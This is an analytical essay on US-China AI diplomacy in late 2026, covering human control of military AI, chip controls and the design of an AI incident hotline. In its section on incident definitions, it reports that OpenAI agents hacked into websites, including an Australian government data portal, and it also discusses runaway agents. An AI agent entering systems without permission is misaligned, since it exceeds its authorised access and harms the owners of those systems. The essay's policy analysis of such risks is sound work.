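Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The most striking result came from a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes what Bessent told CNBC. He made three claims about what the presidents had accepted, and they aren't equivalent:

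- Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes.
- It should not be autonomous for "major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Suppose an officer orders an attack by a hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. This would satisfy the third version, since a human launched the operation, but break the first, because software made each decision to strike. It might also break the second, depending on what "major" and "autonomous" mean. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* similarly asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike.

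The Chinese government's published account doesn't settle the matter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The statement doesn't mention military decisions, and it is Xi's own proposal, not a joint commitment. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports, citing the Chinese readout, that both sides pledged more cooperation on AI. But in Xinhua's English version, the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

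Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since he had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump and his claim is compatible with Xi's words about human control. But the promise appears only in the American account, which makes it weaker than the 2024 nuclear statement that both sides published. Beijing could later deny the promise without contradicting anything it has put in writing. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

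It also doesn't appear to have changed anyone's plans. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, had announced in September that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Two Senate bills that would preserve human judgment in the use of military AI hadn't passed. A Pentagon directive updated in 2023 already called for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, so on the weaker readings the United States had promised little new.

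Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes them more modestly. None of these guardrails has a published text. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts Xi's call for human control with Trump's rejection of global rules on the day of the meeting. Trump's positions can be reconciled, because a president can reject rules made by a global body and still accept a few that he negotiates with one rival.

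### Did the November session take place?

United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November and that the two teams had discussed the agenda and participants in person and online. At the end of the month it was unclear whether the round had taken place.

The trade talks suggest how soon confirmation of the AI session might come. A new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry reported the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The ministry announced no specific agreements and no date for another meeting. The AI session was planned for a Friday, so a few days without an announcement would prove little. If neither side mentioned the session for weeks, the most likely explanations would be that it had been postponed or had gone badly.

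On 10 November Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were "establishing", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but the public evidence shows only a decision to create the channel, so it is too early to call it a success or a failure.

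Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is closer to what Singer had recommended than anything in the September texts. Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin on 24 November, would go further and have the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could still impose its own requirements.

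### Chip controls in the same weeks

Neither AI arrangement restrained the two governments' actions on chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The new rules cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, which Ansari had identified as a gap in the earlier controls.

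The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. If the United States enforced the rules fully and China found no substitute, China could lose more than a third of the computing power it had been expected to have. Enforcement is rarely that complete, and some Chinese companies would buy domestic chips instead, so the real loss should be smaller, but nothing in the AI talks has stakes of this size.

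The rules also make a future duty to report compute harder for China to accept. A Chinese report that listed rented sites would show the Commerce Department where to enforce its new restrictions, which makes honest reporting riskier.

Washington still let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier AI chip, under licence. Bessent said they had placed few orders because China was trying to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. If he is right about the orders, permission to buy these chips is worth less to Beijing than supporters of a chips-for-safety bargain assume. Access to better chips or rented computing power might be worth much more, but Washington has been most determined to withhold those.

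Three other disputes ran alongside the talks:

- Model distillation. American companies have accused Chinese developers of distilling their models at least since January 2025, when OpenAI said it had evidence against DeepSeek. Intellectual property was expected on the September agenda, but neither of the AI items that came out of the summit deals with it.
- Alliances. When a reporter asked about the American supply-chain pact with nine other countries, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "closed and exclusive" circles and to drawing ideological lines in AI, according to China News Service. This is some evidence that Beijing sees such groups as hostile, though not that it has become more secretive because of them.
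- Cyberattacks. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

China's response to the chip rules was surprisingly restrained. Its commerce ministry said the rules violated the understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but that China still had "many options".

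Much of this patience depends on the trade truce between the two countries, which expires in January 2027. BigGo Finance reported that the presidents had agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. Reuters reported more cautiously, and probably more reliably, that the truce and planned cuts in import duties were left to another meeting between Trump and Xi in Miami in mid-December. Xi also has a reason to keep relations calm because the Communist Party will hold a leadership congress in 2027. Neither president has wanted a quarrel since the AI talks began, so it isn't yet clear whether the talks would continue during one.

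### Do the talks survive because they ask so little?

On a hopeful reading, narrow arrangements survive rivalry because the parties give up almost nothing by making them. This fits well with what happened in November, when the United States tightened its chip rules just before a summit, China called the rules a breach of trust, and Xi still asked for more communication on AI safety three days later. Bessent made the same argument when he said that human involvement in military operations had "nothing to do with competition". If both governments think an accident would hurt them, they can want a hotline and a technological lead at the same time.

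The record before 2026 gives less support to the idea that talks last when they require little of governments. The Geneva talks required as little as the present dialogue and lapsed after one round. In July 2024 China also suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan, even though those talks had placed no limits on China. A government has little reason to leave such talks, but it also loses little by leaving to make a point. Taiwan came up again in Shenzhen, where Xi told the Americans to avoid major disruptions to the relationship.

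A more pessimistic reading is that the arrangements are limited because rivalry blocks anything that would constrain either side. Trump's statements are direct evidence of this on the American side. In September, after agreeing to the channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, he told Fox News that he wouldn't accept regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

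Chan also thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more comfortable with the talks. If so, rivalry could undermine even the present arrangements. The White House might decide that sharing testing methods had become too risky if a new Chinese model overtook the best American ones.

But the texts may also be thin for reasons other than rivalry. The negotiators had little time in September, the United States has no general federal duty for companies to report incidents, and both governments would need to agree on technical terms that their own experts still argue about. These obstacles would slow even two friendly countries. In its article, Yuyuan Tantian asks for deadlines, a list of the events to report and a response to failures to report, which suggests that at least some people on the Chinese side would accept a stronger duty in principle. They might change their minds once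 somebody proposed a text.

The hopeful and pessimistic readings both predict a shallow arrangement that stays in place during a trade dispute, so the past few months don't show which is right. If the arrangement is shallow because of haste and technical difficulty, the governments should be able to define an incident and name their contact points within a few more rounds of talks. If they held several rounds and still had no definition, or chose one so narrow that it excluded every incident of 2026, rivalry would be the better explanation. At present the pessimistic reading seems stronger for limits and the hopeful one for notification, because the incident channel could be useful without slowing either country's developers.

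### What the incident channel would need

#### A definition and a trigger

Stephen Wu, an investor AFP consulted, asked whether an incident would be a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Each would involve different officials. A stolen model is mainly a commercial and legal dispute, and a market crash might have no clear culprit. The best type of incident to start with is probably an AI agent getting into foreign computer systems without anyone's permission, because the victim could mistake it for an attack by the other state.

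This has already happened to a third country. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. The Australian case also raises a problem of definition, because a duty to warn only of attacks on the other party would have left Washington free to stay silent, even though an early warning about such agents would have been useful to Beijing.

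According to Yuyuan Tantian, the governments still have to agree on a scale for the severity of incidents, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then need to decide how quickly to report incidents and which details to share. A deadline between governments is realistic only if companies report to their own governments sooner. If Washington promised to warn Beijing within 24 hours, the reporting deadlines in California's and New York's laws would usually be too long, so Washington would often have to rely on companies to volunteer the information.

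Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that his state could try out cooperation before the federal government did. California could test reporting forms and severity scales, but Washington would have to take part in any channel between the two national governments.

#### Someone to answer

Each government needs an office that answers at any hour, with interpreters and technical staff who can understand a message about a model's behaviour. The office also needs authority to contact companies and the military quickly. The trade officials who lead the dialogue would be a poor choice to run it.

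Even when a communication line works, either side can decline to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing to acknowledge every message within an hour, even if a full reply took longer. Regular test calls would show whether they met that deadline.

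#### Protection for what is shared

A useful warning might identify a company, a weakness in its security or an ability that its model wasn't known to have. Bessent's remarks about dangerous Chinese models give Beijing reason to worry that if it admitted a problem, Washington would use the admission to justify tighter export controls. The governments could promise not to use warnings for sanctions, trade measures or public accusations, but that promise would be as hard to enforce as a similar one about compute reports.

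They could also keep the message short. To stop a runaway agent, the victim mostly needs to know which systems the agent is targeting, how to recognise its traffic and whether its developer can shut it down. The sender doesn't have to hand over the model's weights or code.

But a message that reveals nothing may not be believed. Suppose AI agents from one country damage the other's power grid, and officials there see a 30 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, the first government calls to explain with a certain probability. If it was an attack, that government may call anyway and lie. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the victim's suspicion afterwards:

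| Chance of a call after an accident | Chance of a false call after an attack | Suspicion after a call | Suspicion after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 20% | 9% | 77% |
| 40% | 20% | 18% | 36% |

In the top row, the call achieves nothing because an attacker would call just as often. In the middle row, callers have to supply evidence that is hard to fake, such as logs the victim can compare with its own. A call is then very reassuring, but silence becomes alarming. In the bottom row, the government often fails to call after an accident because the company hasn't told it what happened. Its silence causes less suspicion than in the middle row, but only because the victim has learned to expect it.

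A good channel makes it more dangerous for a company to hide an incident from its own government. If both sides relied on prompt calls, a laboratory that reported an accident a week late could make it look like an attack. This is a strong reason to fix domestic reporting before promising fast alerts abroad, as Triolo suggested when discussing what a hotline would require.

### What the first call would reveal

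The channel's first real use would be much better evidence of how well it works than another summit statement. Comparing the date of the call with the date of the incident would show whether companies were telling their governments in time. If an American agency called before the incident became public, the channel would have done better than the EU's reporting duty may have done after the Hugging Face hack. If the agency called only after a newspaper reported the incident, the call would have been a courtesy that added little information.

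It would also matter who was at fault. A government loses little by warning its rival about criminals who use an open model, since it can present itself as a fellow victim. A government reporting a failure at one of its own leading laboratories would be far more encouraging. Outsiders might not hear about such a call for years, and both governments would have good reason to keep it quiet, so a channel that appears unused might be working.

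How a government handled the first call would probably determine whether it received a second. If Washington passed a Chinese warning to the companies at risk and kept the source private, officials in Beijing would have some evidence that they could share such information safely. They would be unlikely to call again if Washington used the details to argue for the next round of chip controls.
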